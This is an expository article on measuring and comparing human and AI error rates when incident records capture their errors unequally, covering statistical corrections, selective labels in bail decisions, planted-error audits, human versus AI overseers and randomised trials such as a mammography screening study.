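Philosophers have debated a related double standard in how well AI and people must explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge or loan officer can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may be rationalisations and don't reveal the mental processes behind it. They argue that AI should have to give the kind of reasons we accept from people, and that demanding a full account of its inner workings could keep useful systems out of the fields that need them most.

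Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their main example is the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX that killed 189 people. A faulty sensor gave the plane's stability software the wrong angle, and the software pushed the nose down. The important fault was that the design depended on a single sensor. Explaining the crash by saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would miss this fault.

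An algorithm's design is far easier to inspect and change than a human brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms do, and that we should hold algorithms to higher standards by default. They accept that other considerations can override this default, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque system that would do a great deal of good. More recently, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this matters more than revealing how it reached the decision.

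This debate is about explanations, and neither side supports measuring error rates unequally. If we examine a design closely because we can fix it, we need to know how often it really fails. A regulator who wants a stricter standard can state and defend one, but a biased measurement is a mistake even when it produces the decision the regulator would have preferred.

A deliberately stricter standard for AI can lead to the same decision as unequal records in the 1,000-task example. Suppose a regulator will approve an AI only if it makes no more than half as many errors as people. The AI makes 60 errors and people make 100, so the AI fails, and the regulator knowingly accepts 40 extra errors per 1,000 tasks in return for a margin of safety. If the developer reduces the AI's errors to 45, it passes.

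A regulator that compared only the recorded rates would reject both versions. With 90% of its errors recorded, the improved AI would have about 40 on record against the people's 30. To look better than the people, it would have to make fewer than 34 errors, so the regulator would in effect require AI to be three times as reliable as people, without intending or realizing it. If AI errors are the ones that go unrecorded, as in the second example, a regulator making the same comparison would approve an AI that made almost twice as many errors as the people it replaced.

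## Can incomplete records be corrected afterwards?

Unequal records need not lead to a wrong decision if someone can work out how many errors each record misses. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this, many of them for counting cases of disease. Each method needs either information that an ordinary error record does not contain or an assumption in its place.

### Working backwards from known capture rates

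The simplest case is an organisation that knows its capture probability and its false-flag rate, the share of correct tasks that someone wrongly records as errors. Its record then consists of captured errors plus false flags:

recorded rate = capture probability × true rate + false-flag rate × (1 − true rate).

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

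true rate = (recorded rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (capture probability − false-flag rate).

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the same formula for AI models that grade other models' answers.

In the 1,000-task example, the people's recorded error rate is 3.0% and their capture probability is 30%. If there are no false flags, their true error rate is 3.0% ÷ 30% = 10%. The AI's is 5.4% ÷ 90% = 6%, so the corrected rates correctly show that the AI makes errors less often.

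Now suppose that some of those entries are mistaken, because reviewers flag 1% of correct tasks as errors for both the people and the AI. The same two records then imply true error rates of (3.0% − 1%) ÷ (30% − 1%) = 6.9% for the people and 4.9% for the AI. The AI's error rate is still lower, but by 28% instead of 40%.

An organisation rarely knows the human capture probability exactly. If it checked its record for 30 known human errors and found 10, the 95% confidence interval for that probability would run from about 19% to 51%. The table shows the true error rates that the two records imply over roughly that range.

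| False-flag rate on both sides | People, 20% captured | People, 30% captured | People, 40% captured | People, 50% captured | AI, 90% captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Without false flags, the AI does at least as well as the people at every capture rate considered, although its advantage could be anything from zero to 60%. With 2% false flags, the AI does worse than the people if the record captures more than about 28% of human errors. A small uncertainty about the rate of false flags can therefore matter as much as a large uncertainty about the capture rate.

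*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction when comparing human and AI reviewers of scientific papers. An AI model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of other pairs. At those rates, a recorded match rate of 20% needs almost no correction, but a recorded rate of 5% falls to about 2%. The study reached the same conclusions with and without the correction.

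The formula fails if its rates were measured on different work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of rates for several AI models assumes that the judge errs equally often on all of them. That assumption is even riskier when comparing AI with people, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. The formula also becomes unstable when the capture probability is barely higher than the false-flag rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

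Measuring these rates takes human effort that might be better spent looking for errors directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on exam-style questions. In one, people checked a random sample of an AI model's answers. In the other, a second model judged the answers, and people checked only enough of them to correct for the second model's mistakes. Even under ideal conditions, using the second model reduced human checking in only 6 of 56 pairings of models.

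An empty record cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the company's automated check reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 defects. When the recorded rate is zero, the formula gives a true rate of zero or less for any capture probability.

In 125 of 220 conversations, the AI judge that scored the agent noted a suspected bug. But the check did not use these notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. No formula could recover the missing errors, but rereading the notes would recover some of them.

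### Estimating unseen errors from two records

An organisation that doesn't know its capture probability can sometimes estimate it from a second record. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Likewise, if a second search finds half of the errors in the incident file, it has presumably found about half of all errors. This method is called capture–recapture, and Chapman's version of the formula works better than simple division when the numbers are small:

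estimated total = (errors in record A + 1) × (errors in record B + 1) ÷ (errors in both + 1) − 1.

Suppose people made 100 errors in 1,000 tasks, and their incident file contains 30 of them. Reviewers who have not seen the file check all the tasks and find 50 errors, 15 of which are also in the file. The estimated total is 31 × 51 ÷ 16 − 1, or about 98. This is close to the true total of 100, although the two records together contain only 65 different errors.

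The method assumes that an error's presence in one record doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. If staff tell the reviewers about 10 of the 15 reported errors the reviewers had missed, the second record grows to 60 errors and the overlap to 25. The estimate falls to 72. If staff pass on all 15, it falls to 65, as if every error were in at least one of the records.

Such links between records are common. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives the example of a death at work in Norway, where the doctor who examines the body may hear about the circumstances after the police and labour inspectors have been notified. In a software company, an outage report may prompt the code review that finds the fault, so the review is not independent of the report.

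Two records can't show how strong such a link is. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three, but a third record doesn't always solve the problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) simulated a population of 200,000 and three lists, with people on two of the lists sometimes referred to the third. Assuming the lists were independent gave an estimate of 154,400. They also analysed real lists of problem drug users in England, where four models that all fitted the data perfectly gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000.

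Capture–recapture also gives too low a total if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. In the earlier example of hidden AI errors, the AI makes 150 errors and people make 100. Suppose 50 of the AI's errors are obvious and 100 are hidden by smooth wording, and each of two reviewers catches 80% of the obvious errors and 5% of the hidden ones. Each reviewer finds 45 errors, and about 32 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates that the AI made 63 errors, so it appears to make far fewer than the people, even though the reviewers worked separately.

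In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people separately read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, with 8 in common. From these counts, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of about 17 faulty conversations, only one more than the two readers found between them. But both readers worked from the same transcripts and instructions, so they may have overlooked the same subtle faults.

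The estimate can also be too high if the two records tend to contain different kinds of errors. In the study of cancer inpatients that Hibbert and colleagues reviewed, a chart search found 79 harm events and staff had reported 21, with only 2 in common. The formula gives 586 events in total, but one more event in common would have reduced that to 439. The overlap may have been small because staff report kinds of harm that charts don't show well.

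### How unequal would recording have to be?

Even if nobody can estimate the probability that an error gets recorded, limits on that probability may be enough to show whether people or the AI do better. Suppose the recorded error rate is 3% for people and 5.4% for the AI, and a manager is confident that the record contains at most 40% of the people's errors, at least 80% of the AI's, and no false flags. The people's true error rate is then at least 7.5% and the AI's is at most 6.75%, so the AI does better.

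Without such limits, the possible range is usually too wide to be useful. If reviewers check 200 of 1,000 tasks and find errors in 20, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the other 800 tasks are all correct, to 82%, if they are all wrong. Choi and colleagues distinguish this range from a confidence interval, which depends on how reviewers chose the tasks. If they chose the 200 at random, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 15%.

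A critic can also ask how unequal the recording would have to be to explain a finding. VanderWeele and Li (2018) proved a rule for this in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*. If one side's recorded error rate is R times the other's but their true rates are equal, then either the capture ratio or the ratio of their false-flag rates must be at least R. In the 1,000-task example, the AI's recorded rate is 1.8 times the people's, so a capture ratio of 1.8 would be enough to explain the whole difference, and the actual ratio is 3.

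This rule works well for separating strong road-safety findings from weak ones. Cummings compared all of Waymo's reported contacts with police-reported human crashes and found that Waymo's crash rate was about four times the human rate. In San Francisco, the human crash rate measured by sensors is about 11 times the rate in police records. A capture ratio of 4 is therefore plausible, and the fourfold difference is weak evidence that Waymo drives less safely than humans.

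Teoh and colleagues found the opposite. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, while Waymo had 1.28 comparable crashes. Unequal recording could explain that difference only if human crashes were at least 3.2 times as likely to be counted as Waymo's. But half of human crashes go unreported, and adding them raises the human rate to about 8.1, which is higher than Waymo's rate of 7.45 for contacts of every kind. Unequal recording could therefore hardly explain Waymo's lower rate unless the company had hidden many crashes.

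These calculations address only recording and don't account for differences in roads, traffic or the difficulty of the work. A placebo outcome, such as the new features that He and colleagues counted alongside bug fixes, can help detect such differences but can't recover errors missing from the records.

### Mistakes that leave no outcome

Some human errors can't be counted. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial can err by releasing someone who then fails to appear in court, or by jailing someone who would have appeared. Courts record failures to appear, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) is named after this gap in the data, which arises because the decision determines whether its outcome can be observed.

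Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) examined bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear, the only risk that state law allowed judges to consider. Judges had released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. These figures reveal many questionable releases but don't show whether any detentions were needless.

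To get further, both teams used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges should see similar defendants. Suppose that each of two judges hears 1,000 cases:

1. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to appear.
2. The strict judge releases 800, and 150 fail to appear.
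3. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and researchers remove the riskiest 100 as if it had jailed them.
4. The researchers know how those 100 behaved, because the judge released them. If 50 failed to appear, 130 failures remain among the other 800.

The algorithm's 130 failures can be compared with the strict judge's 150 because both released 800 people. Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. Lakkaraju and colleagues call the method contraction.

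In the New York data, stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges, and failures to appear in court were 18.7% lower. If an algorithm had selected the same number of additional defendants by predicted risk, failures would have fallen by 32.9%. The algorithm could have matched the judges' 18.7% reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points in the share jailed. More than half of the stricter judges' additional detentions were therefore unnecessary for that reduction, although no single detention can be shown to have been a mistake.

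The method fails if strict judges hear more dangerous cases than lenient ones. Kleinberg and colleagues found no such pattern in defendants' recorded characteristics, after allowing for the court, the day of the week and the year. The method also tests only the choice of whom to jail among people a lenient judge released. To estimate the effect of replacing judges' decisions entirely, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

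A judge may have jailed someone because of a threat or a sign of drug use that was not recorded in the data. If so, the assumption is too favourable to the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden factors.

Analysts often correct a selective sample by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely observed. A released defendant who had a 10% chance of release, for example, counts ten times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this can't work for defendants whom every judge would jail, because there are no released defendants of that kind to weight. They suggest treating unanimous expert decisions as correct. That may help to train an algorithm, but it can't be used to compare the algorithm with the experts,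 because it assumes that the experts made no mistakes in those cases.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups when some outcomes are missing. If nothing is known about why those outcomes are missing, the data give only a range of possible results. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, that range is sometimes enough to show that an existing algorithm is inferior whatever the missing outcomes were, and to construct one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

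Getting a single figure instead of a range requires two assumptions. People with the same recorded characteristics must have the same risk whether or not their outcome was observed, and everyone must have had a real chance of being observed. The first is false if judges act on relevant facts missing from the data, and the second is false for defendants whom no judge would release. Liu and colleagues compare algorithms with one another, so their results don't show whether an algorithm does better than a judge.

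Later studies comparing algorithms with judges have had mixed results, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*. Rambachan reanalysed the New York data under weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes, but it was unclear whether replacing every decision with the algorithm's would be an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied a simpler risk score that some courts already use and found that its recommendations were wrong more often than judges' decisions.

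### When a correct AI alarm counts as a false one

Studies of medical tests have the same problem if only the patients a human reader flags get the test that confirms a diagnosis. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each read the same 1,000 scans, 20 of which show cancer. Only the patients the radiologist flags have a biopsy, and the hospital counts everyone else as healthy.

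| | Radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 | 40 |
| True share of cancers found | 70% | 85% |
| Cancers flagged, out of the 14 on record | 14 | 12 |
| Recorded share of cancers found | 100% | 86% |
| Recorded false alarms | 50 | 45 |

The AI found five cancers that the radiologist missed. Because those patients had no biopsy, the record counts all five as false alarms by the AI and none as misses by the radiologist. The record therefore shows the AI finding fewer cancers than the radiologist, although it found more.

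Reweighting can't correct this record, because no patient flagged only by the AI had a biopsy. The hospital needs a small number of new tests. If the radiologist also flagged 10 of the healthy patients the AI flagged, the AI alone flagged 35 patients: 5 with cancer and 30 without. Following up those 35 would show that the AI found more cancers than the radiologist, 17 compared with 14. It wouldn't establish either one's exact error rate, because the one cancer that both missed would remain undetected.

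A company creates a similar bias if it checks only the answers its AI is least sure of, because confident mistakes go unrecorded. Choi and colleagues show that the company can avoid this bias and still use the AI's stated confidence by dividing the answers into groups by confidence, checking a random sample from each, and weighting the results by group size. In their simulations with GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, checking 200 answers this way typically gave an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of that figure.

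### Which existing comparisons can be rescued?

Correcting incomplete records can make a comparison between AI and humans usable if there is some evidence of what share of each side's errors was recorded, and the conclusion holds for all plausible values of those shares. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers meets both conditions, although the exact size of the difference remains uncertain. The bail data can also be reanalysed, within limits, because judges differed in leniency and received similar cases.

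Public databases of AI incidents can't be corrected in this way, because they contain no count of human errors to scale up. An employer's incident file is more promising, but only if the employer measures what share of errors gets recorded in that job, for instance by planting errors, instead of using a rate measured elsewhere.

If a company has kept its AI's output and its employees' output, along with the material both worked from, reviewers can estimate both true error rates by checking a random sample of old tasks from each. This method does not rely on the incident file, but it requires reviewers who can recognise the errors. If the work left no trace, as when a driver fails to check a mirror, or if a decision prevented anyone from observing its outcome, the company has to collect evidence from future cases.

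## How should a fair comparison be designed?

An organisation can avoid most of the problems described so far by planning its comparison before looking at any errors. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators should first decide what they want to claim and then work out what evidence the claim needs, but that they too often start with whatever data they have, such as logs or incident reports.

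They also need to decide whether to test the AI alone or together with the people who will use it. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these tests answer different questions. If clinicians will correct every AI draft, a hospital should compare the corrected drafts with notes that clinicians write themselves. Comparing raw drafts would count errors that clinicians would have removed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using cheap tests of the AI alone for screening, and keeping trials with real users for systems close to deployment.

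### A protocol in eight steps

| Step | Bias it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down what counts as an error and how to grade its severity | Changing the standard after seeing the results | Time to write and test the rules |
| 2. Draw both sides' tasks at random from the same pool | Giving one side easier work | Some tasks go to a worker who would not normally do them |
| 3. Use one reporting threshold and one measure of exposure | Counting small slips on one side only, or mistaking more work for worse work | Throwing away some accurate records |
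| 4. Remove signs of who did the work | Looking harder at one side, or trusting it more | Editing, which can add or remove errors |
| 5. Have the same reviewers judge both sides in mixed order | Applying two review standards | Reviewers' time |
| 6. Plant known errors in both sides' work | Catching a larger share of one side's errors without knowing it | Building realistic errors and taking them out afterwards |
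| 7. Give disputes to someone who does not know the author | Settling close calls in one side's favour | Another expert |
| 8. Report severity as well as counts | Treating a typing slip like a wrong dose | Larger samples, because severe errors are rarer |

Written rules matter most for grading severity. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two AI models grade how important facts were to a clinical note. Without written rules, the models' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.18. With rules, a different pair of models reached 0.66, but they also graded different facts, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement. Two clinicians who applied the rules chose the same grade as the models for 25 of 32 findings and were never more than one grade away.

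The rules should also define an error by comparison with the source material, such as the recording of a consultation, because people's own work makes a poor answer key. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers often treat as answer keys. The audit found material discrepancies between every note and its transcript, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many were missing facts, which a clinician may have left out for brevity.

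Applying one threshold can exclude a lot of data, as when the IIHS researchers set aside more than three-quarters of the automated-vehicle crashes in their sample.

The way a team settles disputes can also change the result. A physician on Fox's team who hadn't seen an AI model's grades agreed with it on one of ten facts it had rated critical. After reading the model's reasoning, the physician agreed on six. Fox and colleagues attribute the change to clinical context that a fast first reading had missed, and the physician had graded 24 facts in under eight minutes. But people may also defer to a confident argument. A referee who needs to hear arguments should hear those from both sides, with the names removed.

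### What if reviewers recognise the AI's style?

Removing names does not hide an AI's usual phrasing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. The evaluators correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors'.

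Even blinding this poor removes most of the bias. Participants believed an AI had written 73% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors' replies, a difference of 23 percentage points. With names attached, the difference would have been 100 points. Suppose reviewers catch 15% fewer errors when they believe an AI did the work, which is about the size of the effect on Greek teachers who thought an AI had marked too harshly. If only the belief matters, imperfect blinding would reduce the gap in errors caught from 15% to about 3.5%.

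Newer models may be easier or harder to recognise than GPT-3.5, so each study should test whether reviewers can identify the author by asking them to guess after they have judged the work. The study can then compare the results from reviewers who guessed right with those from reviewers who guessed wrong. Putting all the work into one template also helps hide who wrote it, though someone has to check that the reformatting didn't change the content.

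### How many tasks and planted errors?

A comparison needs enough tasks to separate a real difference from luck. If the two error rates are p and q, the number of tasks needed on each side is roughly

tasks per side = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the 1,000-task example used throughout, the AI makes errors in 6% of tasks and people in 10%. Detecting this difference takes 7.85 × 0.1464 ÷ 0.0016, or about 720 tasks on each side, if reviewers find every error and raise no false flags. The table shows what happens with less reliable reviewers.

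| Errors caught | Correct tasks wrongly flagged | Recorded AI rate | Recorded human rate | Tasks needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 720 |
| 70% | 0% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 1,050 |
| 70% | 2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 1,460 |
| 70% | 10% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 3,430 |

False flags increase the number of tasks reviewers must check more than missed errors do. Missing 30% of errors raises that number by about half, and wrongly flagging a tenth of correct tasks more than triples it again. Training reviewers to raise fewer false flags may therefore cost less than having them check more tasks.

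Comparing severe errors also requires a large sample. If one error in ten is severe, the rates to compare are 0.6% and 1.0%, and distinguishing them takes about 7,800 tasks per side even with perfect reviewers.

Giving both sides the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed. If the AI and the people tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so that both get the same 4% of all tasks wrong, about 390 shared tasks are enough instead of 720 for each side. But if their errors are unrelated, sharing tasks barely reduces the number needed.

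All these figures assume that errors are independent. That is unlikely if a few people do all the human work, because a careless clinician makes many of the errors. Suppose ten clinicians write 72 notes each, and 5% of the variation in errors comes from differences between clinicians. Their 720 notes then provide about as much information as 160 notes by 160 different people. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same ones for more notes.

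Discovering that a record captures human and AI errors at different rates takes far fewer planted errors. If the ordinary record captures 30% of human errors and 90% of AI errors, planting 15 errors on each side gives about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A manager could run this test in a week and, if it showed a difference, would know not to compare the two recorded rates.

Correcting those rates takes many more. If the record captured 5 of 15 planted human errors, the true capture probability could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. To show that the AI really makes fewer errors, the organisation needs enough tasks and enough planted errors to keep the combined uncertainty small:

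| What the organisation counts | Errors captured (people, AI) | Tasks per side | Planted errors per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the ordinary record | 30%, 90% | 2,000 | 290 |
| Entries in the ordinary record | 30%, 90% | 3,000 | 150 |
| Entries in the ordinary record | 30%, 90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| Errors found in a blind review | 70%, 70% | 1,500 | 95 |

These figures are approximate and assume no false flags. With fewer than about 1,500 tasks per side, the ordinary record contains too few real errors to support the comparison, however many errors are planted. The blind review needs half as many tasks as the second row, but someone has to read all of them, whereas using the ordinary record only requires the organisation to count entries it already has.

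### Are planted errors like real ones?

Planted errors give an accurate estimate of capture probability only if reviewers find them about as easily as real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to apply a definition. A company that planted only wrong digits would estimate a capture probability of 82%. If half of its real errors were wrong digits and half required applying a definition, the true figure would be about 57%.

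Omissions are especially hard to plant. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, but their AI checkers accepted only 71 of the results. The checkers rejected most of the others because the fact survived somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts the researchers mapped appeared in more than one place, so a test made up only of clean omissions would leave out a common kind of real omission, in which the main statement is missing but a passing mention remains. These omissions were also the hardest to find. The best of eight ordinary AI checkers did no better than guessing on notes where a full restatement survived.

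One remedy is to copy errors that earlier reviews found in real work, in the same proportions. This still leaves out errors that nobody has found, so the estimated capture probability will tend to be too high. If such errors are more common in the AI's work, the comparison will favour the AI.

A good study would plant two kinds of errors and report the results for each separately. Putting an identical wrong dose into an AI note and a clinician's note tests whether reviewers treat the two sides alike, but not whether the AI's usual mistakes are harder to spot than people's. Testing that requires planting errors typical of each side's own work.

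Planting errors in live work can also do harm. If a reviewer misses a wrong dose planted in a real patient's file, the patient could receive it, and the test is useful mostly because it shows which errors reviewers miss. Hospitals should therefore plant errors in copies of notes. Other organisations can plant them in the live system if someone keeps a list of them and removes them before anyone acts on the work.

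### Comparing human and AI overseers

Organisations also have to choose who checks the work, and here the comparison is of errors caught instead of errors made. A good overseer catches a large share of the errors present and raises few false alarms. Planted errors suit this comparison because the organisation knows how many there were to find.

Human overseers can miss most of the errors in AI output. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. A clinic that counted only the errors its physicians corrected would have recorded about a third of the planted errors at most.

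AI overseers have a different weakness, which is that they often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error, and tested eight versions of an AI judge, a model that reads the transcript and scores or passes the note. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges rated the flawed copy below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Omissions such as a missing allergy are harder to catch because the note has no sentence about them to check against the transcript, as it would for an invented symptom.

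Asking the judge model several times, rewording its instructions or letting another program optimise them made little difference. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. These rates come from planted omissions, and Fox and colleagues found that the flagging thresholds did not carry over to real notes from commercial products.

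An AI checker for research papers did better on its own test material. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) made three copies of each of five papers written by team members and planted six mistakes in each copy. The checker, built on GPT-5, found 60.0% of the 90 mistakes on average over three runs, including 66.7% of the mathematical mistakes and 53.8% of the wrong cross-references. To measure false alarms, the researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

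Across 2,500 published papers, the checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of these were real and the checker found 60% of all real mistakes, the papers contained an average of about 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or 6.5, real mistakes each. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones, and the checker had reported something serious in each of the 60 papers. The researchers who confirmed the mistakes also knew they were judging the checker's findings.

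The 60% concerns mistakes in machine-learning papers, while the physicians' 25% to 33% concerns mistakes in messages to patients, so the figures don't show that AI is the better overseer. A fair comparison must give the same planted errors to people and to an AI, which neither study did.

Such a comparison must also count false alarms and review time, because an overseer can catch every error by flagging everything. One method tested by Fox and colleagues flagged 98.7% of correct notes. Suppose 1,000 notes include 60 with an omission, and a clinician needs five minutes to check each flag. The table applies the two rates above and adds a physician who spends three minutes reading each note, catches 30% of the omissions and wrongly flags 1% of the other notes.

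| Overseer | Omissions caught | False alarms | Clinician's time | Minutes per omission caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, cautious version | 15 | 25 | 3.3 hours | 14 |
| AI, more sensitive version | 22 | 58 | 6.7 hours | 18 |
| Physician reading every note | 18 | 9 | 50 hours | 167 |

On these assumptions, the more sensitive AI catches seven more omissions than the cautious one, and each extra catch takes 27 minutes. Whether that time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an omission does. The physician seems to take a lot of time per omission caught, but would also notice other kinds of problems. All three miss most of the 60 omissions.

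*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) makes a similar calculation for SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. It simulated staff checking cases for mistakes before the state pays out. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags, even though the simulation counted a false flag as taking a reviewer as long as a real one. However, the study assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right, and nobody has yet measured either rate for this work. The simulated AI also could not flag income that an applicant never mentioned.

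A fair comparison should also count the time people spend correcting AI work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and in some cases could add to clinicians' editing work instead of reducing it.

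### Assigning the work at random

In a stronger design, researchers randomly assign cases to the AI or to people, then count an outcome that others record in the same way for both groups. This avoids having to judge individual errors. Random assignment makes the two groups of cases alike, apart from chance differences. The outcome must be one that neither the AI nor the people can affect by looking harder.

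In breast screening, a fair comparison can use interval cancers as its outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They usually come to light through symptoms, whether a person or an AI read the earlier scan. Counting the cancers found at screening would favour whichever method detected more tumours, including those that might never have caused harm.

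*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. The trial therefore compared two ways of organising radiologists' work and did not test AI alone.

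| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to treat AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, so AI-supported reading narrowly met that standard. The AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

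The higher sensitivity partly reflects how sensitivity is calculated. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if interval cancers stay the same. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If both groups had found 5.0, the difference in interval cancers would have raised sensitivity by about 2 percentage points instead of 6.7. Finding the extra cancers may still be a real benefit, since most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

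Not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier scans of 119 women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 31% and nothing abnormal in the rest. If the same holds elsewhere, a method that halved reading errors would reduce interval cancers by only about 16%. A neutral outcome such as interval cancer protects the comparison from bias, but it can make a large difference in reading errors look small.

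Trials like this are also slow and need many participants. With nearly 106,000 women, MASAI had only about 175 interval cancers to compare, and the researchers waited up to two years for them to appear. A hospital choosing between two AI scribes could not do the same, but it could randomly assign appointments to AI or handwritten notes and count the corrections that pharmacists or patients later request, provided they don't know who wrote the note.

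### What published guidance asks for

Several groups have published rules for comparisons of this kind. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to be true before operational data can support a claim that one system is better than another. It covers five points:

1. The outcome must represent the ability in question.
2. The evaluator must state the exposure.
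3. The claim must stay within the conditions of the test.
4. The evaluator must document how events enter the data.
5. The evaluator must disclose who had access to the data, who chose the comparison group and how independent the evaluation was.

The fourth point is the most relevant here, but documenting how a record works doesn't show what share of errors it captures. Lin and colleagues have also only proposed the contract and have not yet tried it on a real system.

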